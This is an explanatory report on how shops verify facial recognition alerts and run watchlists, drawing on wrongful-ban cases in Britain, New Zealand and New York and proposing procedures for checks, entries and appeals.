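People are generally worse at comparing faces of an ethnicity other than their own, according to research that White and colleagues cite. But in their own study, participants were right more often when the applicant was not white (52%) than when the applicant was white (48%). The researchers suspect this was because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and found closer lookalikes.

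The same could happen with a shop's watchlist. If one ethnic group is overrepresented on it, innocent visitors from that group are more likely to closely resemble someone on the list. Staff from other groups may then find the two faces especially hard to tell apart. This is a problem for the New Zealand supermarkets, where the Privacy Commissioner relied on human checks to limit the risk of bias in the software. To know whether the checks limit that risk, a store would have to compare how often its staff reject alerts for different groups.

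Time pressure and long sessions of comparing faces also make people less accurate. Time pressure is more likely to affect shop staff, because they know that the person may soon reach the shelves or the exit. Long sessions matter more for a supplier's analysts, who may compare faces all day. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither compulsory rests nor a change of desk was enough to keep people accurate.

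### How far the experiments apply to a shop

Checking an alert in a shop is harder in some ways than the tasks in the experiments, and easier in others. Shop staff have worse pictures, less time and perhaps an angry customer to think about. The false matches they see are lookalikes that have already passed the software's threshold. But they usually have only one pair to judge, and a Foodstuffs North Island watchlist picture is at most two years old. They can also watch CCTV footage that shows the person's height, build and walk.

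The most important difference is that participants in these experiments had to choose even when they were unsure, whereas an employee who cannot tell can leave the customer alone. This may partly explain why staff in the Foodstuffs trial made only nine known wrong approaches, far fewer than one would expect from the laboratory results if most of the unconfirmed alerts were false.

The percentages therefore poorly predict how often shop staff will be wrong. The broader findings are that comparing strangers is difficult, experience alone does not help, and some people are much better at it than others. These findings are more likely to apply to shop staff, since they held for both students and professionals. None of the experiments tested the situation Rajah and Arnold were in, where staff have to find one person among many moving customers.

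### When a second checker helps

Suppose an employee accepts 30% of the false matches she sees, which is close to the error rates in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment. Adding a second employee with the same error rate could reduce the share accepted a great deal or not at all, depending on how the two work together.

| How the shop checks | False matches on which staff act |
|---|---|
| One checker | 30% |
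| Two checkers who decide separately and must agree | 9% |
| Two who must agree, but the second copies the first half the time | About 20% |
| Two who must agree, but the second always copies the first | 30% |
| Two who decide separately, and either can confirm the match | 51% |

The 9% is 0.3 × 0.3. If *a* is the chance that each person accepts a false match and *c* is the chance that the second simply copies the first, the chance that both accept it is

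*a* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*)

With *a* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5, this gives 0.195. The last row of the table shows how a second checker can make things worse. If an unsure manager keeps asking colleagues until one agrees with her, each extra opinion adds another chance that a false match will be accepted.

Even two employees who never confer are not fully independent, because a blurred picture or a close lookalike can mislead both. Suppose half of all false matches are easy and each employee accepts 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each accepts 50%. Each employee still accepts 30% on average, but both accept 1% of the easy matches and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Refusing to act on poor pictures would remove many of the hard cases, while adding a third checker would do little about them.

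Adding a second checker also means that staff miss more correct matches. If each employee wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, the two together confirm only 81% of them, and the shop takes no action on nearly one listed person in five. For a shop, this is usually a better mistake than accusing the wrong person, because staff can still watch a listed person they have failed to confirm and may get another chance on the next visit, but they cannot undo a public accusation.

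The nod probably removed any protection Rajah might have had from being approached by three people. If the other two relied on it, they were copying their colleague. All three also needed to compare Rajah with the door picture. A second opinion on whether that picture matched the watchlist would not have helped him.

### A procedure for checking an alert

Foodstuffs North Island's August 2026 procedure, which uses two trained employees, is a good starting point for checking alerts. The company also trains them to check CCTV footage carefully, and a second employee verifies the account that staff later add to the person's entry.

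The procedure could be stricter. It does not require the two employees to decide separately. Its "reasonably identical" standard requires them to judge whether the faces look alike, which the software has already established. They need to decide whether the faces belong to the same person. A store can also send a contracted guard after the match is confirmed. The guard may not have seen either picture, and the procedure has no separate step for checking that he has found the right customer.

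The table gives a fuller procedure. E marks steps supported by experiments or records from real systems, and S marks steps that are sensible but lack that evidence.

| Step | In the Foodstuffs procedure? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reject the alert if either picture is too poor to compare | Quality check for watchlist pictures only | E |
| 2. Two trained employees compare the pictures separately, without seeing the match score, the notes or each other's answer | Two employees, not necessarily separate | E for hiding the answers; S for the notes |
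| 3. Each answers "same person", "different people" or "cannot tell" | Asks whether faces are "reasonably identical" | S |
| 4. Nobody acts unless both answer "same person", and a manager cannot overrule them | Both must confirm; overruling not addressed | S |
| 5. One of the two finds the customer, using the door picture, clothing and CCTV, and confirms who it is before anyone speaks to them | CCTV training, but no separate step | S |
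| 6. The alert expires after a few minutes unless staff have kept the person in sight | No | S |
| 7. One employee approaches discreetly and checks again if the customer objects | A respectful process after a misidentification | S |
| 8. Staff record the outcome of every alert, including those they reject or do not follow up | Detailed for confirmed matches | E |
| 9. The employer chooses checkers by a test and tells them how they did | Training only | E |

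Research shows that people make more mistakes with degraded pictures, but it does not give shops a precise limit to use in the first step. A simple rule would be that both eyes must be visible, nothing may cover the nose or mouth, and the picture must be sharp enough for the employee to describe the features she is comparing. Staff could apply it in a few seconds, before forming an opinion about who the person is.

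The second step cannot make the check completely blind. Staff see an alert only when the software has found a match, so they always know its answer. The employer could get round this by occasionally sending a test pair that shows two different people and looks like a real alert. White and colleagues suggest that managers in passport offices could insert known matches to measure how often staff miss them. In a shop, known mismatches would be more useful, because they would show which employees accept false matches and would make false matches common enough that staff keep expecting them. The system should reveal the test as soon as both employees have answered, before anyone goes looking for a customer.

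The notes on an entry should stay hidden until both have answered, because an employee who has just read that a man punched a colleague may find it harder to judge calmly whether the faces match. Once they have confirmed the match, they need the notes to decide whether it is safe to approach him. If the entry concerns serious violence, the shop could warn other staff to keep their distance while the two decide. A mistaken warning does little harm to a customer if nobody follows or confronts him.

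Step 5 would be easier if the alert showed the whole person and the time they came in. Bars, arenas and some casinos can avoid much of the problem by checking people at the entrance, while the person in the picture is still in front of the door staff. In a supermarket, staff should assume the person may have left. If they cannot find anyone who matches the door picture in both face and clothing, they should close the alert.

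Small shops may not have two employees free to check an alert. The second checker could be at head office or at the supplier, provided that they see both pictures and answer without knowing what the first checker decided. A remote checker can compare the pictures but usually cannot confirm that the employee is about to approach the right customer, unless the shop's CCTV shows both people. If no second checker is available, the alert should serve only as a warning to staff.

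How staff approach a customer matters most when all the earlier checks have failed. Paul reports in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* that Rajah said staff surrounded him, with a guard on one side and two managers on the other, and that one of them escorted him out while neighbours watched. One employee could instead have asked him to step aside and told him that the shop thought he might be someone it had barred. If he denied it, the employee could have looked at the door picture again or asked a colleague who had not yet been involved to do so. Staff should not demand identity documents, since most customers do not have to carry any, and should not take away anyone's shopping while the identification is still in doubt.

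Foodstuffs North Island reviews its watchlists every quarter and removes entries for reasons such as "excessive false positives". Finding those entries depends on staff recording the alerts they reject as well as those they confirm. Sainsbury's logs reported misidentifications, according to IBTimes UK, but a log of complaints omits customers who leave without complaining and false matches that staff catch in time. For each alert, a shop should record how old it was when staff acted, what each checker answered, whether anyone approached a customer, and whether that customer was the person on the watchlist.

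Such a record would also show whether the second checker is judging alerts independently. Two people who each accept 30% of false matches, and who decide independently, should disagree on 42% of them. If a store's two checkers never disagree across hundreds of alerts, they may both be exceptionally good, but it is much more likely that one is copying the other. Their answers on the test pairs would show which explanation is right.

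## Whether the person belongs on the watchlist

A ban can be unjust even when the software and both checkers identify the visitor correctly, because nobody at the door looks into whether the visitor did what the watchlist entry alleges. The BBC's *Man 'branded a thief' after shop's facial recognition error* reports that after staff removed Byron Long from a B&M in Cardiff, Facewatch said its "system worked exactly as it should". This was true in that the software recognised the man B&M had listed.

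### Three accusations

Facewatch's system listed Long for allegedly stealing £75 worth of goods on 9 April 2025. He had bought seven £1 packets of cat treats that day. Twenty days later, an employee called him a thief in front of other customers. He asked what he had taken, and staff could not tell him. He eventually obtained the CCTV footage, which showed him paying for the cat treats, as Shipton (2026) reports in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

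In the statements that Shipton and the BBC quote, neither B&M nor Facewatch explains where the £75 came from. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* raises the possibility that another transaction was involved. If someone else took the goods, an employee may have picked the wrong face out of the footage. It may also be that nobody watched the footage before making the entry.

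Facewatch told Long that its authorised users must confirm their submissions are accurate, and that it had suspended the user responsible. By February 2026 the ICO was seeking information from both companies. The regulator had warned Facewatch in 2023 that it might consider enforcement action if anyone reported further incidents.

Danielle Horan was on the watchlist for allegedly stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls from a Home Bargains in Greater Manchester on 8 May 2025. The manager of the Salford branch made her leave on 24 May without telling her why. On 4 June, staff at the Fallowfield branch surrounded her as she came in with her 81-year-old mother. She learned of the allegation only after repeatedly emailing Home Bargains and Facewatch, and then found the payment in her bank records, according to the BBC's *Facial recognition error sees woman accused of theft*. Facewatch then told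 her that a review had shown she hadn't stolen anything. Home Bargains later apologised, as Saatchi and Quinn report in *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban*.

Facewatch blamed a mistake in the store. It also told Asian Trader that an audit had put its system's precision at 99.99% (*Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter*). Both alerts about Horan would count as correct in that figure.

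The third case is less clear. Managers at a Sports Direct accused a woman of being a thief on the basis of a Facewatch record that she had stolen a pair of shoes the year before, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026). The group calls her innocent but does not explain what cleared her or how the error came to light. The theft may never have happened, or the software may have confused her with another woman who committed it, which would make this a false match. Deleting the entry would solve the problem if there was no theft, but would take a real thief off the list if the software confused the two women.

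The BBC reports that more than 35 people have complained to Big Brother Watch that they were wrongly on a watchlist. This count doesn't show how often entries are wrong, because some of these people may have done what their entries allege, and other people with wrong entries may never have found out why a shop turned them away.

### What the supplier can check

Facewatch's moderators assess CCTV footage and witness accounts before they list anyone, according to GB News, but the company told Horan that it "relies on information submitted by stores". Both statements can be true. If a store uploads a clip of a customer putting toilet rolls in her trolley and an employee's statement that she did not pay, a moderator cannot know that she went to the till two minutes later, because the store has the rest of the footage and the till records.

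The evidence that cleared Long and Horan therefore existed before anyone accused them. Horan was lucky to have paid in a way that left a bank record. A customer who pays cash and throws away the receipt has only the store's records to rely on.

Relying on the store is even riskier if an employee lies. A guard could list a customer he dislikes, or invent a theft to explain missing stock. Requiring him to confirm that the entry is accurate would not stop him. Having a second employee check the entry might, but this is less reliable if she is his friend or works under him. Somebody outside the store should therefore watch the footage, and the business should track whose entries it later has to delete. Honest employees can also make bad entries if their employer rewards quantity, as Rite Aid did when it pushed security staff to enrol as many people as possible.

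### Suspicion, belief and conviction

Facewatch lists people whom a subscriber reasonably suspects of an offence. Foodstuffs North Island requires staff to "reasonably believe, based on supporting evidence" that a person did one of the acts it specifies. Belief is a stricter standard than suspicion. An employee can suspect a customer who keeps looking over his shoulder, but would need more evidence to believe he had stolen something.

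The list of grounds probably matters more than this difference in wording. Foodstuffs North Island includes theft only if the items are of high value, which would exclude Horan's toilet rolls. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition QA briefing* (2026) describes a woman in her sixties whom Home Bargains falsely accused of stealing paracetamol, priced at 39p according to Asian Trader. The high-value rule would exclude that too. A customer may simply have failed to scan something this cheap at a self-checkout, and footage cannot show whether it was deliberate.

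Other parts of the Foodstuffs rules are harder to apply. Staff may not list anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability, but they often have to judge age and disability from CCTV. Long has mental health problems that no camera would reveal. Staff can also list people for "verbal assault", and a customer wrongly accused of theft may well shout at them. Unless the approvers look at what happened beforehand, the shop could replace a false entry for theft with a technically accurate one for abuse.

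How sure should a business be before it lists someone? Suppose listing a guilty person does an amount of good *B*, by preventing further offences, and listing an innocent person does an amount of harm *H*. If *q* is the chance that the person is guilty, listing them does more good than harm on average when

*q* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If wrongly listing someone does as much harm as rightly listing someone does good, the business needs to be more than 50% sure. If it does four times as much harm, the business needs to be more than 80% sure, and even then almost one in five of those who only just qualify will be innocent. Nobody can measure *H* and *B* precisely, but the formula shows why one standard does not suit every entry. An entry that only tells staff to be careful around a man does him little harm, so a credible report that he threatened a cashier may be enough, but barring him from the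 shop requires better evidence.

A list limited to people with convictions would address much of the campaigners' complaint about the lack of hearings, and neither Long nor Horan would have been on it. Retailers can reply that it would also omit most offenders. Police have told Foodstuffs stores that they do not attend minor thefts, and a theft that nobody investigates does not lead to a conviction. Even an offender who is prosecuted could return many times before the trial.

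This is a strong argument against requiring a conviction, but it does not justify listing people on suspicion alone, because a shop can check its own footage within hours, without the police. The public may also expect more than suspicion. Biometric Update reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults for Facewatch, 67% supported systems that keep only the images of known offenders, which would exclude people a shop merely suspects.

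### How long and how widely an entry applies

Facewatch and Foodstuffs North Island both limit how long an entry lasts. But Foodstuffs' published rules do not specify which offences warrant the full two years and which warrant two months, so someone who punched a cashier could get the same term as someone who stole a leg of lamb.

An entry can also outlast the evidence for it. If staff confronted Long three days before the footage was due for deletion, B&M was keeping footage for a little over three weeks. His entry could have stayed on the watchlist for many months after the footage was deleted, with nothing left to check it against. The woman at Sports Direct faced an allegation about the previous year. A business that wants to keep an entry should keep the part of the footage that supports it, and delete both at the same time.

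A mistaken watchlist entry can also lead to its own extension. Under the Foodstuffs rules, returning in breach of a trespass notice is a new ground for listing someone if the notice was for harmful behaviour. If the original accusation was false, the person's only offence may be coming back to buy food. Before extending an entry, staff should therefore recheck the first incident or find misconduct other than the return visit.

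Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch warned that when businesses share watchlist entries, a person in Horan's position could be barred from "all of your local food shops" (Big Brother Watch, *Manchester woman falsely placed on a facial recognition watchlist calls for ban*, 2025). Suppose four shops share a woman's entry and she visits each of them once a week. If the software detects her on 90% of her visits, she can expect between three and four alerts in the first week.

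Sharing also increases the benefit of a correct entry, but mainly when the person steals from many shops. Someone who took toilet rolls once is unlikely to steal from the chemist next door, so warning the chemist prevents almost no theft, while a mistaken entry does as much harm there as elsewhere. This is a good reason to share only entries for repeated or violent offences. A common database does have the advantage that a single deletion can clear the person everywhere. If several Foodstuffs stores have each listed someone separately, that person may have to deal with each store.

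### Madison Square Garden's lawyers

Some disputes are about the reason for a ban rather than whether an allegation is true. In June 2022 Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, began barring lawyers whose firms were suing its owner, until the lawsuits ended. It identified hundreds of them from profile pictures, according to Malone's *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues*. The company was usually right about where the lawyers worked, but people objected to its reason for excluding them.

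Madison Square Garden banned every lawyer at firms that were suing it, including those who had nothing to do with the lawsuits. When a mother accompanied a Girl Scout troop to Radio City Music Hall, which belongs to the same group, staff turned her away because her firm was suing the company (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*). The company argued that its policy affected only 0.8% of New York's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law. But even a small number of bans can discourage firms from taking cases against the company. The New York State Bar Association's *Working Group on Facial Recognition Technology and Access to Legal Representation* (2023) quotes State Senator Brad Hoylman, who saw a pattern of the owner, James Dolan, "punishing those who he views as his corporate adversaries".

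A Garden spokesperson told Lane that people have always recognised each other's faces and now simply do it electronically. But a doorman who could recognise one lawyer his employer disliked could not memorise hundreds of them, so the company could hardly have enforced the ban without the software.

The lawyers had some success in March 2023, when the Appellate Division, First Department, held in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023) that New York's Civil Rights Law requires the company to admit people with valid tickets to plays and concerts. The law does not cover sport, so a lawyer could insist on entering the Garden for a concert but not for a basketball game. The court also lifted an order that had forced the company to admit ticket holders, because the law provides for money instead. The penalty is $500 for each refusal, according to FOX 5 New York's *Appeals court*,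 and a company of this size can easily afford that.

One of the lawyers, Myron Rabij, won a ruling in June 2023 after the company turned him away from its Hulu Theater even though he had a valid ticket, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act* (2023). That December the appeal court reversed his $600 award. ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain* explains that his firm had not opposed the reversal and dropped its suit because the case that had led to the ban was over. A ban that ends with the underlying lawsuit is hard to challenge because the lawyers may get back in before a court decides their complaint.

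Two other challenges ended without a ruling against the ban itself:

- A federal judge dismissed a class action under a New York City law against profiting from biometric data. He reasoned that deterring lawsuits was not a direct profit from the data, according to ID Tech's *Judge dismisses biometrics lawsuit against Madison Square Gardens*.
- In July 2026 the state liquor authority dropped its charge that the ban broke the Garden's duty, as a licence holder, to admit the public. The Garden and two sister venues paid $10,000 each over an unrelated paperwork offence. The authority said this was no endorsement of the policy, as Kost (2026) reports in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*.

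Biometric Update's *New York Knicks owner sued following biometric data breach* describes a newer lawsuit, from June 2026, over a theft of visitors' data, including biometric tracking logs. The lawsuit will not decide whom the Garden may exclude.

New York's legislators have proposed two remedies. A City Council bill would ban businesses open to the public from identifying customers by face or other biometric features. Customers could claim up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. By August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of the mayor's administration, but not of the council's speaker, according to Lane. The Council had not passed it by 13 November, when the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, renewed its call for such a ban. A state bill would extend the right of admission to cover sporting events. It was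 still in committee in July 2026, according to the New York State Senate.

The state bill would let the Garden keep scanning faces but not use the results to keep a lawyer with a ticket out of a basketball game. The city bill would let it exclude the lawyer only if an employee recognised him without the software. The city bill would also stop a shop from using the software to recognise someone who had stabbed a member of staff. Neither bill would set rules on who may be on a watchlist. A rule limiting lists to people who have harmed staff, customers or property would keep lawyers like this one off the Garden's list and still let the shop use the software to recognise the attacker.

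### Checks before an entry takes effect

Before staff turn anyone away because of an entry, it should pass these checks:

1. The conduct is on a published list of grounds, all of which concern harm to people or property. Suing the business, criticising it or complaining to staff is never a ground.
2. Someone who was not involved in the incident watches the footage from before it began until the person left, and confirms that the watchlist picture shows the person who did it.
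3. For theft, staff compare the footage with the till records. If the person paid, or may simply have missed an item, there is no entry.
4. The entry states what the person did, when and where, and what they took, in enough detail for staff to explain it to them.
5. A second approver from outside the store examines the same evidence. The entry names both approvers, and the store manager cannot overrule them.
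6. Staff leave out anyone who may be under 18, and consider whether illness or disability explains what happened.
7. The entry has an end date that reflects the seriousness of the conduct, and the business keeps the supporting footage until then.
8. Other businesses receive the entry only if the conduct was violent or repeated, and only after somebody independent of the first business has checked the evidence.

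The first check would have kept the lawyers the Garden banned off its list, and the second and third would have protected Long and Horan. The fifth mainly protects against malice. Foodstuffs North Island already publishes its grounds, requires two approvers and sets a maximum term, but its rules do not require an approver from outside the store or a comparison with the till records.

These checks would probably not take much time. Foodstuffs North Island counted 18,217 incidents in 2025, or about 60 per store. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every incident, the checks would take about 30 hours per store a year. Stores with more crime would need more time, but they would also benefit more from an accurate list.

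When a threat is urgent, such as a man saying he will come back with a knife, the store should warn its staff immediately, without waiting for the approvers. It can do so with a provisional entry that applies only at that store and expires after two days unless both approvers confirm it. If there is no footage, as when someone threatens an employee in the car park, the approvers would have to rely on witnesses. One employee's word could support a warning to colleagues, but a ban should need a second witness or other evidence, such as a recording or a message from the accused person.

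## How a wrongly banned customer can clear their name

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, 67, to leave because a Facewatch entry linked him to a theft. Carroll (2026), summarising a Guardian investigation in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*, reports that he phoned and emailed Facewatch but got no answers. He learned that the entry was wrong only after he made a subject access request, a demand under data protection law for the information an organisation holds about a person.

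Donaldson (2026) reports in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* that Facewatch sent Clayton a photograph and accused him of hiding goods in a bag and stealing them. He also asked Home Bargains and the police for CCTV footage. After a review, Facewatch told him that he should not have been on its system and permanently deleted his details. Clayton wanted an apology from Home Bargains, which declined to comment.

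Facewatch said it had acted promptly "as soon as the matter was brought to our attention". That is consistent with Clayton's account if the company counts from his formal request rather than his first phone call. Deleting his details stopped the alerts, but it also destroyed evidence of who had accused him and why, unless Facewatch kept a separate record.

### What other customers had to do

When Warren Rajah asked Sainsbury's staff in Elephant and Castle why he had to leave, they pointed to a notice in the window and told him to contact Facewatch. GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* reports that he had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to learn that he was not in its database. Facewatch had no entry to correct, and he could not learn from its answer why staff had picked him. Sainsbury's had the footage of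 the confrontation and knew which employees were involved.

Facewatch had an entry about Byron Long, in Cardiff, and at first he could not find out what it was based on. According to a statement supporting his complaint, quoted by the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, he did not receive the "incident data" when he made a subject access request. He eventually got the video, and B&M confirmed that Facewatch no longer had his data.

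Shops follow no obvious scale in what they offer afterwards. B&M offered Long a £25 voucher, while Sainsbury's sent Matt Arnold £150 in vouchers, which he gave to a food bank, IBTimes UK reports. A voucher is also of little use to someone who no longer wants to enter the shop. Long had not been back to the B&M by February 2026, according to Shipton.

Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, called the Guardian's three cases "extremely rare" compared with more than 500,000 alerts a year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. But the Guardian's investigation also found that shoppers struggled to understand why staff had approached them or how to challenge it. When it is harder to complain, a company will know about fewer of its errors, so its record will look better.

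### The accounts given in Parliament

In late October 2026, people who said shops had wrongly accused them met Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, in the House of Commons. Big Brother Watch brought them to the meeting, which was a campaign event and not a committee inquiry, so nobody tested their accounts against the shops' records. According to Big Brother Watch's *Victims expose the reality of facial recognition use in shops*, the group had invited Facewatch and the chief executive of Sainsbury's, but neither came.

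TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes a couple who had gone to Home Bargains for vitamins when staff accused the husband of shoplifting and ordered him out. "I was scared to go into a shop," he said afterwards. The managers do not seem to have let the couple answer the accusation, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026).

Another woman had to leave a Budgens because she had supposedly stolen "loads of meat" the week before, although she and her husband had not visited the shop for months. Her case would be harder to clear up than Long's because he could point to a purchase, while she has no receipt for a visit she did not make. The best evidence is the footage of whoever took the meat, which the shop has. If it shows someone else, the shop still has to work out whether the software matched the wrong face or an employee approached the wrong customer.

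Gardner asked whether one of the cases came from a fault in the algorithm, an honest mistake by an employee or something else. Customers cannot find this out themselves. People at the meeting also said that the signs with QR codes at shop entrances gave them too little information once they were in a dispute. TechRadar found that the code at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich leads to Facewatch's privacy policy, so a customer needs a charged phone and mobile data to read it.

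### What data protection law offers

British law gives a customer several rights over an entry, and they do different things.

| Right | What the customer can ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the entry, the picture and any footage of them | The business may withhold material if releasing it would hamper crime prevention or expose other people |
| Correction | Changes to anything inaccurate | The business may answer that the entry accurately records what an employee suspected |
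| Restriction | A halt to using the entry while the business checks whether it is accurate | The business may go on using it to protect other people's rights |
| Objection | An end to using their data, for reasons particular to them | The business may refuse if it has compelling grounds |
| Erasure | Deletion of the entry | The business may keep data it still has lawful grounds to use |

A business normally has one month to respond to any of these requests, and can take two more if the request is complex. Video may be deleted before then. Facewatch keeps cropped pictures of shoppers' faces for up to seven days, and B&M seems to have kept its footage for only a few weeks. It is a criminal offence to destroy data to avoid handing it over after an access request, but not to let a routine deletion go ahead. A customer should ask the shop on the first day, in writing, to save the footage of both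 the alleged offence and the confrontation.

The right to restriction comes closest to suspending a ban. If Long had disputed the entry's accuracy and asked for restriction, Facewatch would have had to stop comparing shoppers' faces with his until somebody had checked the entry, unless it could rely on an exception. A shop could plausibly claim that it needed the entry to protect its staff if a customer had punched a cashier, but not if he was accused of stealing toilet rolls.

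It is safer to ask for access and restriction together, and then for erasure once the evidence has arrived. Someone who asks for erasure first may get off the list quickly but then find that nobody can explain how they got onto it.

People also have a right to contest a significant decision that a company makes about them with no meaningful human involvement. Retailers say that trained staff decide to turn someone away. If that is true, this right does not apply, even though the employee has only compared two faces and, knowing nothing about the alleged theft, cannot review the accusation.

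Since 19 June 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required organisations in Britain to make it easy to complain about data protection, for example by providing an electronic form. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, look into it and report the outcome "without undue delay". This duty came too late to help Clayton, whose emails went unanswered. It would help the next person in his position get a reply, but it sets no deadline for the shop's decision and doesn't require the shop to let them in while they wait.

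Under New Zealand law, if a business refuses to correct a record, the person can have their own statement attached to it. An employee who reads that a customer says he paid and that nobody has checked the till records may treat an alert more cautiously than one who sees only the word "theft".

### The regulator's limits

A British customer who can't resolve the matter with the shop can complain to the ICO. The ICO was still gathering information on Long's case in February 2026, more than nine months after staff had turned him away. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can ask a tribunal to make the ICO deal with the complaint or report on its progress, but the tribunal will not decide whether the customer stole anything.

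The ICO also cannot easily tell how common such cases are. It said in reply to an information request that it does not record facial recognition as a reason for the outcome of a complaint, so staff would have to search the files by hand to count the relevant ones. The ICO could fix this by adding a category to its database. Until it does, neither its complaint figures nor the companies' statements can show whether mistaken bans are becoming more common as the systems spread.

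### Why shops do not owe a fair hearing

An English court could quash a decision by a council or government department that took something important away from a person without telling them why or listening to their answer. This procedure, judicial review, applies to bodies that exercise public functions. It doesn't cover a shop's decision to turn a customer away, because the shop is exercising an owner's private right.

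Acting together does not by itself expose businesses to judicial review. In *R (Boyle) v Haverhill Pub Watch* (2009), a man challenged his ban under a scheme in Haverhill, Suffolk, whose member pubs agreed to bar the same people. The High Court held that the scheme, although supported by the police, was not exercising a public function, so he could not use judicial review. A shared watchlist does much the same thing using cameras and software. A direct link to the police would give a banned shopper a somewhat better argument, particularly if officers asked for the ban, but the Haverhill ruling suggests that cooperation with the police is not enough on its own.

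In Queensland, Australia, the police rather than businesses impose some bans, and the banned person can appeal. Police can ban someone who has behaved violently or disruptively from licensed premises in a particular area for up to a month, and can extend the ban to up to three months in total. The person gets a written notice, can ask the police commissioner to reconsider, and can then go to the Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal. ID scanners at late-night venues enforce the ban.

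Banned drinkers in Queensland know who banned them, when the ban ends, and where to appeal. But the ban takes effect before any appeal, and a one-month ban may end before a tribunal hears the case. The statutory appeal covers only official bans. If a nightclub imposes its own ban, the customer has to dispute it with the nightclub, even if the same scanner is used to enforce both kinds of ban.

### How much procedure a ban needs

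A shop cannot hold a trial for every disputed bottle of wine. American constitutional law has a method for deciding how much procedure is enough, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The court considered three factors:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much an extra step would help
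- what the extra step would cost the government, including any harm to its aims.

Eldridge lost because the court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he could answer them in writing, have a full hearing later and recover any money due. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before a city cut off welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited for one.

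Neither decision binds a private shop, but the three factors are still a sensible basis for designing an appeal. Suppose the only supermarket in town wrongly bans a woman who has no car and shops there twice a week. She misses about ten trips if her appeal takes 37 days, the longest the Rite Aid order would have allowed, and at most one if it takes three days. A man wrongly banned from a nightclub he visits once a month misses one or two evenings in 37 days, and he can probably go to another club.

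The second factor also favours the supermarket customer. An employee with the till records and the footage can usually establish in minutes whether she paid for something, whereas it may still be unclear who started a fight on a dark dance floor after hours of interviews. The nightclub should still check quickly whether it has the right person, because comparing a document number takes seconds.

The hardest question is whether the ban should continue during the appeal. Let *p* be the chance that the ban is a mistake, *L* the harm to an innocent person of staying banned until the decision, and *D* the harm a guilty person would do if staff let them in. Suspending the ban does less harm on average than keeping it when

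*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *L*)

Suppose a supermarket, the only food shop in town, bans a woman who may have taken a packet of bacon. Keeping her out if she is innocent might do four times as much harm as letting her back in if she is guilty. The supermarket should then suspend the ban if there is more than a 20% chance that it has made a mistake. For a man accused of glassing someone in a nightclub, letting him in if he is guilty might do four times as much harm as keeping him out if he is innocent, so the club should keep him out unless it is at least 80% likely to be wrong. A shop that cannot find any footage on the first day has good reason to put the chance of a mistake above 20%.

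A faster decision reduces both kinds of harm, because an innocent person spends less time banned and a guilty one has less time to reoffend.

The accusation matters as well as the type of business. If a town's only supermarket bans a man for attacking a cashier, it has a strong reason to keep him out, but he still needs to buy food. The supermarket could deliver his shopping or let him collect an order from the car park while it considers his appeal.

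### When nobody can edit the record

A fair decision doesn't help a wrongly banned customer if the person who makes it cannot change the watchlist. The Home Office had a similar problem at the UK border after 2 October 2024, when it replaced its old border control system with Helios, which draws on records held by other parts of government. A dedicated team could correct the old system in real time. Helios users had to report an error to whoever owned the original data, but had no dedicated system for doing so, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

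In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests for corrections to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. Staff also had instructions not to include personal information when reporting an error, which made it almost impossible to find the person's record. Some staff may not have reported errors at all because they did not know how. The ICO concluded that inaccurate information had led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks, and it reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026.

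According to the ICO, a temporary reporting system began on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The first 87 requests were therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. A retailer that receives few complaints should consider whether its customers and staff have anywhere to send them.

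Shared watchlists also divide responsibility. The manager who turns a customer away cannot browse other shops' entries, so may be unable to see the accusation or withdraw it. Sainsbury's referred TechRadar's privacy questions to Facewatch, which relies on what stores submit. The customer can be passed between companies for weeks unless one of them has to take the complaint, get the evidence from the others and change the entry itself.

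### A model appeal

The shop that turned the customer away should handle the appeal, because it is the only business the customer is sure to know about. It can pass questions to the supplier and to the shop that added the customer to the ban list, but the customer should not have to contact them.

| When | What the business does |
|---|---|
| Before the customer leaves | Has an uninvolved colleague compare the customer with the door picture again. If the ban stands, hands over a printed slip with the alleged act, its date and place, a reference number, and a phone number and postal address for appeals |
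| The same day | Saves the door picture, the alert log and the footage of the confrontation, and asks the shop that made the entry to save its footage and till records |
| One working day after an appeal | Confirms that it has the appeal, marks the entry as disputed wherever it is live, and suspends the ban unless the accusation involves violence or a specific threat |
| Three working days for food shops and pharmacies, ten for other businesses | Has someone who played no part in the ban examine the evidence, hear the customer and decide |
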